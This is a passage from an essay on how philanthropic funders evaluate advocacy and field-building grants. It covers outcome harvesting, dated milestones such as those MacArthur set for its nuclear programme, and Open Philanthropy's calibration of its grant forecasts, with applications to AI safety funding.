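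Ricardo Wilson-Grau, an evaluation consultant, developed the method with about fifteen colleagues during the 2000s. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt 2012, revised 2013), a brief funded by the Ford Foundation's Middle East and North Africa office, introduced it to grantmakers. The brief, too, defines an outcome as a change in what people or institutions do, not just in what they know.

Most evaluators compare results with the goals a programme set in advance. Wilson-Grau and Britt argue that this works badly when neither the goals nor the route to them can stay fixed for long. A campaign might lose the vote on its bill, and a ministry might then adopt half of the proposal by regulation a year later. An evaluator checking only the planned goals would record a failure. Starting from what changed can also help the evaluator notice harm, which no programme lists among its goals.

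### The six steps

1. Design. The evaluator and the people who will use the findings agree on the questions and on how much detail each outcome needs. One foundation in the brief wanted to know what eight years of grants had together done to make global governance more democratic.
2. Review of documents. The evaluator reads progress reports, press releases and earlier evaluations, and drafts a description of every change they mention.
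3. Work with informants. Programme staff correct the drafts and add outcomes that the documents missed. Drafts go back and forth several times, which Wilson-Grau and Britt call "ping-ponging".
4. Substantiation. The evaluator asks people who know the facts, and who are independent of the programme, whether they agree with the descriptions.
5. Analysis. The evaluator sorts the outcomes by year, place or type of change, usually in a database, and looks for patterns.
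6. Support for use. The evaluator proposes points for discussion. Wilson-Grau and Britt think evaluators can rarely go further and recommend a decision, because they don't know the other pressures on the organisation.

### Writing an outcome that someone could check

A full outcome statement describes who changed what, when and where; why the change matters; and how the programme contributed. Staff who are used to reporting their own activities find this hard. The brief reproduces a draft that credited a 2008 report on funding for women's rights with inspiring the Rita Fund, a new American fund for women's organisations. The evaluator asked who had created the fund, when and exactly where, and whether the organisation behind the report had done anything more active to influence the fund's creation.

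The same questions would improve a claim by the charity with the ten-week AI safety course:

| Part of the statement | First draft | After the evaluator's questions |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The government is taking AI safety more seriously. | In March 2026 a small country's digital ministry hired its first full-time specialist in testing AI models, a graduate of the course. |
| Why it matters | This is a major step for the field. | Until then the ministry had relied on test results from the companies that sold it the models. |
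| How the programme contributed | Our course played a key role. | The graduate finished the course in November 2025. In January 2026 an instructor told the graduate about the vacancy and wrote a reference. |

The new version contains a much smaller claim, and the ministry's hiring manager could confirm or deny most of it in a short phone call. It doesn't establish whether the ministry would otherwise have hired someone just as good. The rules for a good outcome statement don't require that, only a plausible link between the programme and the change.

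### What substantiation can confirm

One finished statement in the brief concerns M.B., an Iranian defender of women's rights whom the Iranian authorities released on bail in September 2011 after five months in prison. The Association for Women's Rights in Development had convened the groups working for her release, organised conference calls and helped them contact UN agencies. On a sample form for the case, outside witnesses can mark whether they "fully agree", "partially agree" or "disagree" with the description of the release, and with the description of how the association influenced the government's decision. They can also add comments.

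A fellow campaigner could confirm the release and the conference calls, but only officials in Tehran would know why they released M.B., and they are unlikely to complete the form. Substantiation is therefore a decent check on whether something happened but a much weaker one on why. Witnesses also read the programme's account on the form before they give their opinion. Asking them first why they thought Iran had released M.B. would be more informative, because it would show whether they mentioned the association without prompting.

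Evaluators also have a lot of freedom over how much to check. Wilson-Grau and Britt accept checking only a sample, and they let programmes recommend their own witnesses, though donors or allies may choose them instead. The *About OH* page on the Outcome Harvesting website describes substantiation as something to do "if necessary for credibility or deeper understanding".

### A harvest of 454 outcomes

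Catholic Relief Services and Maestral International run Changing the Way We Care, an initiative that helps countries move children out of orphanages and into families. It started in 2018 with money from the MacArthur Foundation, the GHR Foundation and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Its staff had to influence governments, churches and other charities, and could not say in advance what progress would look like, so they harvested outcomes for almost seven years. Wakia and Safronova, who both worked on the initiative's monitoring, describe the process in *Outcome Harvesting within Changing the Way We Care* (2025).

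Staff had collected 454 outcomes by January 2025, some of them substantial. In a companion report on the results, Wakia and Safronova describe how officials in one Indian district redirected more than $240,000 from institutions to services for young people leaving care. The board of a Kenyan orphanage decided in 2021 to stop housing children, and two years later its manager reported that nearly half of them had rejoined their families. But nearly half of the 454 outcomes were promises to act or agreements to work together. Of these, 147 were commitments, such as a pledge by Moldovan lawmakers to end institutional care by 2027, and 68 were cases of organisations coordinating better. Staff counted these deliberately, because early steps help to explain later ones.

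Staff could decide whether the initiative had contributed by using three criteria that Wilson-Grau borrowed from detective work: motive, means and opportunity. The programme must have had a reason to influence the person or institution, done something that could have influenced them, and done it before they changed. These are hoop tests, and almost any busy programme would pass them. A detective would also ask who else had a motive, but staff varied in how much they wrote about other organisations' work.

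The initiative had outsiders check some of the outcomes. The external evaluators conducting its midterm assessment checked 67 in 2021, and a separately hired assessor checked 23 in 2023. Programme and monitoring staff helped choose outcomes that were especially significant, that the initiative had influenced a great deal or very little, or that the staff were unsure about. The assessors read documents and questioned government counterparts and people from peer organisations.

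In 2021 the assessors could not verify 16 of the 67 outcomes. Wakia and Safronova say that missing records and witnesses who had changed jobs made verification harder. Staff kept better records after that, and in 2023 only 2 of the 23 outcomes went unverified. The assessors called for adjustments to 9 outcomes in 2021 and 4 in 2023, some as minor as correcting a name or title. Neither report mentions an outcome that an assessor found to be false. Staff did reject some stories about individuals because they didn't meet the criteria, and considered them for publicity instead.

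So outsiders confirmed at most 72 of the 454 outcomes, or about 16%. Their findings suggest that the laws, budgets and pledges in the database are probably real. They are weaker evidence that the initiative influenced those outcomes, because many of the witnesses came from organisations that had worked with it and had reason to be generous about its role. About 45% of the outcomes occurred within six months of the first activity that staff listed as contributing. Wakia and Safronova take this to show that behaviour can change quickly, but it could also mean that some officials were already about to act when the initiative got involved.

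The harvest affected what the initiative did next. Staff discussed the results every six months. Changing the Way We Care's *Year 5 Evaluation* (2025), conducted by outside evaluators, drew on the database, site visits, and interviews with people the initiative had identified. After this work, the initiative revised its objectives to put more weight on strengthening national and local care systems, and rewrote some of its indicators to draw on the harvest. Programmes should learn from their results in this way, but one that moves its goals towards changes it has already seen will find those goals easier to meet.

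No funder seems to have used the harvest to decide whether to continue funding. The MacArthur Foundation's support ended with the fifth year of what had begun as a five-year initiative, and the US government terminated its award in early 2025 when it restructured USAID.

### The missing denominator

Outcome harvesting records changes but not attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. For example, the programme Changing the Way We Care harvested 26 changes at Kenyan care facilities, such as ending admissions. Kenya had 910 care facilities in 2020, and the harvest does not show whether staff tried to persuade 30 of them or 300.

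In a more worrying example from the brief, evaluators in 2010 harvested nearly 200 outcomes from a €22 million programme of the Dutch charity Oxfam Novib. The outcomes came from 30 of the programme's 38 grantees, and Wilson-Grau and Britt do not explain why the other eight contributed none. Those eight may have been too busy to take part, but if they had achieved nothing, they were the grantees Oxfam Novib most needed to hear about.

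The average cost per outcome means very little, because outcomes have no fixed size. Evaluators harvested 653 outcomes from a $48 million portfolio of the UN Trust Fund to End Violence Against Women, which comes to about $73,500 each. Staff could enter one reform as a single outcome or split it into a pledge, a working group and a regulation. In another case from the brief, managers wanted to know whether their spending had been cost-effective, and their gender equity programme seemed to have few outcomes. But its purpose was to support the other programmes, and the evaluator had assigned each outcome to only one programme. He suggested that the managers discuss cost-effectiveness among themselves.

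### Friendly informants and unreported harm

Most of the information comes from the people whose work is being evaluated. *About OH* presents this as a strength, since they know what they have achieved and want to share it. They don't always exaggerate. Wakia and Safronova think their colleagues were more likely to leave outcomes out, often because the changes seemed too small to mention. Hive, a community-building organisation, estimates that it misses about 30% of its impact because people don't report it. When Hive checked claims of the form "I did X because of Hive", some were wrong, but some people had given it too little credit.

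Wilson-Grau and Britt tell evaluators to ask informants explicitly for negative outcomes, and to warn them that a purely positive list will suggest either that the claims aren't credible or that the programme takes too few risks. They admit that people reporting on themselves are less likely to remember or record harm. The World Bank's (2020) field guide to the method includes a question about setbacks and failures.

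Neither report on Changing the Way We Care describes a harmful outcome, perhaps partly because of the forms staff used. Staff had to state which of the initiative's objectives each submitted outcome contributed to, and a drafting template defined an outcome as a change that actually or potentially represented progress towards family care. An employee who learned that an orphanage had closed in a hurry and sent children back to violent homes would have had no obvious place to record it. The harvest was not designed to find such cases, though the initiative's household surveys might have.

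Defenders can reply that the method is meant for learning in unpredictable settings, and that critics are judging it against a different purpose. Causal Map's *Outcome harvesting* looks at nine questions that two organisations wanted their harvests to answer, and none was about how much of the change was due to the funder. The organisations cared more about whether the outcomes formed a pattern of progress and matched their theories of change. A manager whose plan is already out of date needs to know what is happening now, and can do without a success rate. For that purpose, a harvest is probably better than checking progress against the old plan.

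This defence covers only some of the uses Wilson-Grau and Britt have in mind. They also recommend outcome harvesting for judging a programme's merit when it ends, and one of their sample designs is for managers deciding on the next three years of funding, who do need to know what failed.

### An invented harvest for a university group

Suppose a university AI safety group runs a weekly reading group and a few public talks. Its funder pays an evaluator to harvest the outcomes of the 2025–26 academic year. The organisers report four outcomes, and for each one the evaluator looks for an outsider who can check it.

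| What the organisers reported | What the outsider said | What the evaluator did |
|---|---|---|
| In October 2025 a lecturer added two weeks on AI safety to a computer science course because of the group. | The lecturer had planned this since the spring, but took three readings from the group's list. | Kept it, with a smaller contribution |
| In January 2026 a doctoral student switched to research on detecting deception by AI models after a talk the group hosted. | The supervisor confirmed the switch and remembered the student coming in to discuss the talk the next morning. | Kept it as written |
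| In March 2026 a member won a place on a safety fellowship because of the group. | The fellowship had received the application before the member joined the group. | Dropped it |
| In May 2026 the student newspaper started a column on AI risk at the group's suggestion. | The editor never replied. | Marked it as unverified |

The organisers reported no harm. But the lecturer mentioned in passing that the university's machine-learning society no longer worked with the group, and the evaluator followed this up. In February 2026 one organiser had told the society's members that anyone who took a job at an AI company would share the blame for a catastrophe. The society's committee voted to end joint events and recorded the reason in its minutes. Its president knew four members who had been considering safety research and had since lost interest. The evaluator added this as a fifth outcome, with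 better evidence of the group's influence than the other four had.

The group can act on these findings by apologising to the society and sending its reading list to more lecturers. The findings are harder for the funder to use. If 90 people came to the reading group that year, the harvest covers only a handful of them. There is also no obvious way to weigh one doctoral student who moved into the field against four students who turned away from it. An evaluator who had spoken only to the organisers, or only to the witnesses they suggested, might never have heard about those four.

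### Harvests and success lists in AI safety

No AI safety funder or grantee appears to have published an outcome harvest. Lists of successes are much more common. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, which studies AI governance and trains people to work on it, lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went that year. To turn this into a harvest, GovAI would have to say who took which job and when, explain what its programme had contributed, and let someone outside GovAI check. Coefficient Giving's published career testimonials contain more about influence, but they are self-reported.

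Two evaluations of related work went further than a list. The European AI & Society Fund (2023), which supports groups working on AI policy, summarised its grantees' own reports under its existing objectives and found that all of them had significantly increased their capacity thanks to the fund's money. Drawing on grantees' reports resembles the early steps of a harvest, but a finding that every grantee benefited particularly needs an outside check. The Miami Foundation hired the consultancy Caribou to evaluate an initiative on the ethics and governance of AI that the foundation had helped to fund. In *Evaluation of Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative*, Barry, Horváth and Etulian assessed the initiative's impact in four categories, including building a community of people working on the subject.

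Evaluators can use a true harvest to study a training programme. MSH's *Outcome Harvesting Techbrief* (2025) covers leadership training for people who run primary health care in Ghana and Rwanda, which is similar to field-building. The analysis is also getting easier. In *Strengthening Outcome Harvesting Analysis with AI-Assisted Causal Mapping*, Britt, Powell and Caldas Cabral (2026) used AI to trace links between harvested outcomes and identify other contributors, which could help evaluators spot rival explanations. An AI safety fellowship would also have an advantage over most advocacy groups because it has a complete list of the people it trained, so it could report how many of them had produced no outcome that anyone could find.

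## Theory-of-change milestones: checking progress before the end result

A milestone is an intermediate result that a funder expects by a certain time if its theory of change is right. Because the funder sets milestones in advance, it can also notice what failed to happen, whereas an outcome harvest records only what did.

To set them, the funder takes each step in its theory of change and writes down an observable result, a date, and the evidence that would settle whether the result occurred. It also helps to note which assumption a miss would cast doubt on. The charity with the ten-week AI safety course might write something like this:

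| Milestone | Evidence | What a miss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2026, 70 of 100 students pass a test written by an outside researcher | Marked tests | The course teaches badly or admits the wrong people |
| By December 2027, 10 graduates have research jobs in AI safety | A survey, confirmed by employers | Employers don't value what the course teaches |
| By December 2028, an AI company uses a method that a graduate helped develop | The company's published safety tests, interviews with its staff | The research is weak, or companies ignore research of this kind |

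The dates stop the charity from saying indefinitely that its opportunity hasn't come yet. When a date arrives, the funder has to judge whether the result occurred and whether the grant contributed to it. A company might adopt the method because a regulator insisted, and ten graduates might find jobs because the whole field was hiring. Determining whether the grant helped takes something like a contribution analysis, which is a lot of work to repeat for every milestone, so funders will be tempted to assume they caused any result that occurred.

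### MacArthur's bet on nuclear materials

The MacArthur Foundation used milestones to judge its attempt to reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Between October 2014 and June 2020, it made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. From 2016 it was the largest foundation working on nuclear issues. The consultancy ORS Impact evaluated the programme, and *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

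MacArthur wanted countries to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate their stockpiles. It funded policy research, unofficial talks between countries, and efforts to increase the number and skills of experts in the field. In the short term, this work was supposed to give officials good proposals and keep rival governments talking. By 2025, it was supposed to help produce a stable "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, norms and institutions through which countries limit nuclear weapons. A stable regime would then make it possible to negotiate an agreement on the materials by 2030.

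MacArthur did not set all of this in advance. Its board endorsed the strategy in December 2015, but according to the foundation's annex on the evaluation's methods, its leaders received the theory of change and the plan for measuring it only in March 2019. Staff were still working out one part of the strategy a year later. A funder that sets milestones late can choose ones it is already on course to meet. MacArthur seems not to have done this, because its goals for 2025 and 2030 were still extremely ambitious.

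The 2025 date also depended on MacArthur's assumption that a supportive US president would be elected in 2020 and that stabilising the regime would take that president's whole four-year term. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 made the work harder. In 2017 the foundation moved more money into protecting existing agreements, but it did not significantly change its methods or the outcomes it expected.

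### Friendly witnesses and an unfriendly finding

Most of the evaluators' 146 interviews were with people who had a reason to give favourable accounts: 87 were with grantees and 14 with fellows whom a MacArthur-supported programme had placed in congressional offices. According to the annex, both groups might overstate their influence to keep the foundation's support. The other 45 interviews were with officials and outside experts, some of them former grantees. The evaluators found most of the officials through grantees, who were free not to name anyone. About 90% of the grantees they approached agreed to talk, compared with roughly half of the officials. Foundation staff reviewed the interview questions and advised on whom to interview.

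The evaluators also had evidence that didn't depend on grantees' opinions. A subcontractor analysed public statements from more than 700 Twitter accounts belonging to members and committees of Congress. Another group compiled a scorecard of how legislators had acted on nuclear issues. The evaluators could also use published estimates of the world's nuclear stockpiles.

Gienapp and colleagues found that, in the short term, grantees had produced many credible policy proposals, which had reached senior congressional staff and officials in several countries. Some proposals had probably affected policy. Grantees had argued for years against a plant in South Carolina that would have turned surplus plutonium into reactor fuel, and the government closed the project in 2018. Congress started paying for research into submarine reactors that don't need weapons-grade fuel, at $5 million a year from 2016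 and $10 million in 2019. Congressional staff confirmed that grantees had promoted this. Japan acknowledged in 2018 that it needed to reduce its plutonium stockpile, and its atomic energy commission then issued a policy that included some of a grantee's recommendations.

The plant in South Carolina shows how hard it can be to interpret such a success. Its projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, so Congress had a strong reason to abandon it whatever the grantees said. Officials confirmed that outside groups had shaped the debate, but the evaluators did not estimate how much longer the project would have survived without those groups. Soon afterwards, Congress funded plans to make plutonium cores for nuclear bombs at the same site.

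The evaluators rated many of the gains on a three-level scale. A "palliative" gain slows a decline, a "stabilising" gain keeps the situation from getting worse, and a "transformative" gain improves it. This is fairer than pass or fail when conditions are worsening, since a grantee who keeps two governments talking may have achieved a great deal even if relations deteriorate. The evaluators rated much of the work on the nuclear regime as palliative. But calling a gain palliative requires a judgment about how bad things would otherwise have become, so the rating is easy to earn unless someone tests that judgment.

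The later milestones looked much worse:

| Expected result | What the evaluators found by mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| By 2025, no new countries with nuclear weapons | None so far, but no identifiable link to the grants |
| By 2025, no significant increase in the number of weapons | No significant change, again with no identifiable link, while the US and Russia were improving their arsenals |
| By 2025, little or no erosion of treaties and norms | The US had withdrawn from three important agreements, and a fourth was at risk |
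| By 2025, policymakers treat the regime as stable | Leaders' statements suggested that they saw it as unstable |
| By 2030, a negotiated agreement on materials | Talks on a treaty to end production had stalled |

The stockpiles had hardly changed. The estimate for highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, and the estimate for plutonium rose from 505 to 520. Both changes were within the margins of error.

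The evaluators found no clear "line of sight" from the programme's progress to its goals, meaning that the results so far did not show that the later ones were clearly likely. They also declined to credit the grants with the two measures that had held up.

The bad news is more believable because the people interviewed were so sympathetic to the programme. If it had been on course, grantees would almost certainly have said so, and many would probably have said so even if it wasn't. The evaluators could still reach an unfavourable verdict because MacArthur had defined its later milestones as changes in the world, so grantees' enthusiasm could not make up for the loss of a treaty.

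The MacArthur Foundation could infer little from early success about whether it would reach its goal. Its grantees wrote good papers and met the right officials, but it was mostly presidents and ministers who decided whether to keep a treaty, and grantees seldom had access to them. Gienapp and colleagues suggested that this "inside game" might also need public pressure, which MacArthur had chosen not to fund because it seemed expensive and uncertain. They acknowledged that a hostile political environment might also explain the lack of progress, or that the data might be too limited to detect the grants' effects.

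The theory of change did not specify how far the regime could deteriorate before MacArthur should try something else, and the evaluators recommended working this out. A funder that sets this limit at the start has less room to argue about what a missed milestone means.

### The exit, and whether the milestones justified it

MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding nuclear work, according to its own *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. The programme was one of its "Big Bets", which had time limits and midpoint reviews, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, later gave the missing line of sight as the reason for the decision. But MacArthur described the evaluation as only one of several inputs, and the foundation also had new leaders with other priorities.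 The milestone results gave MacArthur a reason to leave, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have stayed if those results had been better.

Grantees objected strongly. The Arms Control Association, which received $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget from MacArthur, asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why the foundation had not simply changed its goal and moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. This was a good question, because the evaluators had named several openings, including Japan's plutonium and the lack of a framework for managing the risks of new types of reactor. They had assessed one strategy against its own deadlines, and the foundation itself warned that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field would misuse them. MacArthur then left the whole field, to which it had given $460 million over three decades before the Big Bet, according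 to its *Nuclear Challenges*.

MacArthur may still have been right to leave, if its money could do more good elsewhere. The milestones could not show whether it could, because they measured the nuclear programme against its own goals and not against other causes. The result also depended on how ambitious those goals were. If MacArthur had aimed only to keep experts and officials talking, the same grants would have looked like a success.

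Michael Krepon, an arms control expert whose work MacArthur had supported, rejected the test altogether. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that success in this field often means that something doesn't happen, and that every annual bet MacArthur had placed on preventing nuclear war had paid off. He is right that counting treaties misses the disasters that were averted. But his standard would count any nuclear grant as a success until a nuclear war happened, even if the grant achieved nothing.

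The changed political setting is a better defence of the programme. Grantees did not cause the United States to leave its agreements, and perhaps nobody with their budgets could have prevented it. Joe Biden, who favoured arms control much more than Trump did, won the 2020 election just before MacArthur made its decision. The assumption behind the 2025 date was therefore coming true as the foundation prepared to leave. Even so, later events make the evaluators' pessimism look reasonable. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and by 2024 another evaluation found that US policy was moving away from arms control and towards expanding the arsenal. Steadier funding might have helped a little, but it is unlikely to have saved the original timetable.

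### What happened to the final grants

MacArthur spent roughly $30 million more on the field before leaving it, most of it through four groups of grants. Chang and colleagues described the new approach as focused less on specific policy outcomes and more on advancing the field itself, which made it closer to field-building than the original programme.

The evaluators of this last phase conducted 62 interviews, 32 with grantees and 30 with outside experts and funders. They rated each group of grants on a scale with four levels: no progress, some progress, mixed progress and good progress. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives the ratings:

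| Purpose of the grants | Amount | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | Mixed | Alumni found jobs and spoke at events, and grantees had 63 diversity policies and practices, 33 of them new |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | Some | A broader network of scholars, but much of the research was unfinished |
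| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | Some | Better understanding between groups that still distrusted each other |
| Support the field's main organisations | $12.8 million | Good | Nearly half found some replacement funding |

No group scored "no progress". The scale had no rating for a situation that had become worse, and the foundation or its grantees could largely achieve several of the goals themselves. For example, one intended outcome of the $12.8 million was for MacArthur to keep good relationships with the organisations it was about to stop funding. The first evaluation had assessed whether the world was moving towards a treaty, whereas a competent, well-funded organisation could hardly do badly on most of the questions in the second.

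The evaluators also reported problems despite these ratings. A few grantees working to bring in new people noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. A count of people entering the field would have missed this. Most of the field's main organisations, whose group of grants was rated "good", worried about whether they could keep working as before. Recruitment adds lasting capacity only if someone keeps funding the jobs, and the largest funder of these recruits was leaving.

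### Whether interim goals help at all

Teles and Schmitt argued in 2011 that funders should be wary of advocacy plans with a clear sequence of interim goals, such as winning a state ballot or signing up a certain number of co-sponsors for a bill. Such plans appeal to funders because they resemble a company's route to profit. But the process of passing a law is unpredictable, and an early victory may be due entirely to local circumstances, so it may not lead to later ones.

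An interim victory can make the final goal harder to reach. After passing a modest law, politicians may believe they have dealt with the problem, while the campaigners who fought for it may be too tired to continue. The law may also alert opponents who had not been paying attention. Teles and Schmitt wanted funders to ask instead whether an organisation could read a changing situation and adapt to it. They also wanted funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants over the longest feasible period, and to accept many failures in return for a few large successes.

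Several evaluators replied to the article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, where it had appeared. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that nobody can predict exactly how change will happen. He said evaluators ask advocates to state their assumptions so that they can later work out which ones were wrong. On this view, a milestone is useful even when the plan fails. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation added that the field had spent a decade developing tools for the difficulties Teles and Schmitt described, and that the article ignored most of this work.

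Teles and Schmitt criticized a guide whose "logic model" offered 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts from which an evaluator could choose at will. They argued that the choice depends on judgment, and that calling the result a model only makes it feel rigorous. They also complained that most of the new tools tracked signs of progress, such as growing public awareness, and gave too little weight to the opposition.

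MacArthur's experience partly supports both sides. Its grantees reached many of their early milestones while the nuclear regime grew weaker, which is what Teles and Schmitt warned about. But the evaluators could also locate the weak link, between informing officials and changing their leaders' decisions, which is what Devlin-Foltz thought milestones were for. If MacArthur had judged only the quality of its grantees, as Teles and Schmitt preferred, it would probably have concluded that they were skilled and adaptable and continued to fund them. That may have been the right decision, but MacArthur would have been less likely to notice that skilled organisations were pursuing a strategy with little chance of success.

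A funder can reduce the danger of choosing milestones from a menu by choosing them before the work starts and including results that its grantees do not control. It can also track the opposition with a milestone such as "no major treaty collapses", which is missed if the other side wins.

### Grantmakers who bet on their grants

Among AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has the most developed version of this practice. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* explains that the funder began recording numerical forecasts in 2016. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to the form, each with a probability and a date. For example, they might write that there is a 70% chance the grantee will open offices in two more countries by a certain January. After that date, someone marks the prediction true or false.

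Attaching a probability of success to each milestone improves on an ordinary milestone because, over many grants, the forecasts can show whether grantmakers know what their money is likely to achieve. If a grantee misses a milestone that the funder gave a 30% chance, the funder has not necessarily made a mistake. But if half the milestones fail after the funder gave each one a 95% chance, the funder was overconfident.

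*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready to be scored. Staff had marked 743 as true or false, and just over half of those had come true. Most probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happened roughly 60% of the time. The exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. After a reader suggested that small errors at other confidence levels also indicated overconfidence, Prieto ran further checks and found signs of mild overconfidence overall.

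Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If half of all grantees meet their targets, someone who says "50%" every time will be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. Prieto therefore also reported the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217.

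In slides for a workshop, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split that figure into its parts:

0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty)

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Because about half of the predictions came true, the maximum possible was about 0.25, and the grantmakers achieved about 15% of that. They had a fair idea of how much they didn't know, but were not very good at predicting which results would occur. They also didn't seem to become more accurate over time. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more effort might have helped. Untrained participants in a well-known forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, but they answered different questions and could update their forecasts.

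These results were not flattering, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing them. Their main weakness is that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. Prieto acknowledges that staff might have picked easy questions or given themselves the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous ones, perhaps without realising it. Staff had also not scored 487 predictions whose dates had passed, often because they were waiting until the grant came up for renewal, and nobody knows whether these would have scored better or worse. In the slides, Prieto considers outside scorers but expects that confidentiality would be a problem, that the scorers would lack background knowledge, and that grantees might resent the extra questions. These are real problems, but a funder could still send a small random sample of predictions to an outsider.

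The published examples cover several kinds of result. The slides include a sample form with a prediction that a research institute will hire two postdoctoral researchers, publish three papers and run a workshop. The papers and workshop are outputs, and the hires are a step towards producing more of them. One forecast of an outcome was that a charity would help to secure more than 20 promises from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. Two other forecasts are harder to classify. One gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant, and the other gave a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusted would think the work very good. Checking these two would show the funder whether people already inclined to like the grant still liked it.

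Prieto's figures pool grants from all of the funder's causes, so they don't show how well the funder predicted the results of AI safety field-building. Even perfect forecasts would not show what the grants caused, because they don't cover what would have happened without the grants. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving closed a fund that supported forecasting outside the organization, but its grantmakers still make predictions about their own grants. It does not seem to have published another review of the accuracy of these predictions since 2022.

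### Forecasting what a grant would change

FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* tries to include the counterfactual. For each of 18 AI safety proposals open for funding in July 2026, the company's AI forecaster estimated the chance of a specified result by the end of 2028 if the donor gave none, part, or all of the money. The result had to be an action that required commitment from a named outsider, such as a government body citing a group's research in an official document. Passing citations and social media attention did not count.

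AI Safety Camp, a programme in which participants work on research projects, asked for $50,000. FutureSearch estimated a 16% chance that recognised safety organisations would adopt two of the camp's outputs if the donor gave nothing, and a 26% chance if the donor gave the full amount. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, it estimated that full funding would raise the chance of the chosen result only from 78% to 81%. The money therefore seems to make more difference to the camp, although a donor looking only at the chance of success would prefer Tarbell.

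These are much better milestones than counts of hires or workshops, because they require someone outside the programme to act. But nobody will be able to check the most important figure, the difference the money makes, because by 2028 each project will have received only one amount and the forecasts for other amounts will remain untested. FutureSearch also sells the forecasting tool, so it has an interest in the method looking useful. It left out proposals that did not suit its chosen kind of outcome, including Mox, a community resource. Field-building often produces this kind of diffuse benefit, so the best-designed milestones may be hardest to apply where AI safety funders most need them.

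### Reporting against a plan

No AI safety funder or field-building grantee appears to have published dated outcome milestones in 2025 or 2026 and later reported which ones it had missed. Funders and grantees mostly report their activities. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that also runs training programmes, reported that in 2025 it completed a course, gave career advice and hired four summer fellows. It acknowledged that staff departures had disrupted its community-building, and it planned to add one to three empirical researchers in 2026. Readers will be able to check whether it hires them, but will learn little from this about whether its earlier training changed anything.

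Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) compares the year with an earlier aim of preparing to give on a larger scale. The chief executive thought that "we crushed it", and listed a rise of more than 50% in total giving, a new leadership team and two new funds. Those are fair measures of that aim, but they don't show whether the additional grants achieved anything.

The essay *Have we already lost?* makes a more thorough comparison by looking back at the AI safety community's plan as of 2024. The plan included steering talented people into "evals", tests of what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, partly to build political support for limits on AI. The essay concludes that people largely carried out the plan, but that not everything went as intended. One reader objected that the plan belonged to one cluster of organisations, not the whole field. This disagreement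 is a good reason to write plans down with names and dates, because otherwise people looking back can't agree on what anyone was trying to do or whether it worked.

### How long a funder can wait

Almost half of Open Philanthropy's predictions covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, even though the distant future is usually harder to predict. Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too difficult. If so, the forecasts leave out much of what the funder would most like to know about a grant's future.

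The final results take far longer. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote after Open Philanthropy's first ten years that its early grants were old enough to show material signs of impact. Ten years is a reasonable wait for many causes, and Teles and Schmitt would agree, but in AI it covers most of the technology's recent history. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017. A funder that wrote a ten-year plan for AI safety training in 2016 would have had to guess what its graduates would work on, and almost any detailed guess would have been wrong.

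Waiting for final results is also a problem when spending grows as quickly as Coefficient Giving's. A ten-year evaluation of its 2026 grants would arrive in 2036, long after it had spent most of the money the findings could have redirected. Funders therefore have to rely on results that appear within a year or two, although MacArthur's experience suggests that these are weak evidence of whether the final goal will be reached.

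Rapid change also makes the milestones harder to interpret. MacArthur's grantees worked while governments were abandoning arms control, so they might have missed a milestone only because political conditions were bad. In AI safety, by contrast, the growth of the field makes a target such as ten graduates in jobs easier to meet. MacArthur's evaluators refused to credit its grants with favourable trends they could not trace to the grants, and evaluators of AI safety programmes will need to do the same.

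When a funder sets the milestone for the ten-week course, it could prepare for this by recording how many of the 100 students it expects to enter the field without it, and which changes outside the charity's control would excuse a miss or make a success meaningless. If hiring in AI safety doubled the next year, the funder would raise the target from ten by an amount it had agreed before it knew the result. It could still revise the plan as AI changed, provided it kept the old version public and reported results against both versions.

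## Expert judgment: informed insiders, interviews and panels

A funder that relies on expert judgment asks people who know a field whether past work in it was good or proposed work is likely to be. Other methods depend on judgment too, because someone has to decide whether a rival explanation is plausible or how bad things would have become without a grant. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt wanted foundations to admit that they rely on judgment and get better at it.

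### Judging advocates and asking who is listened to

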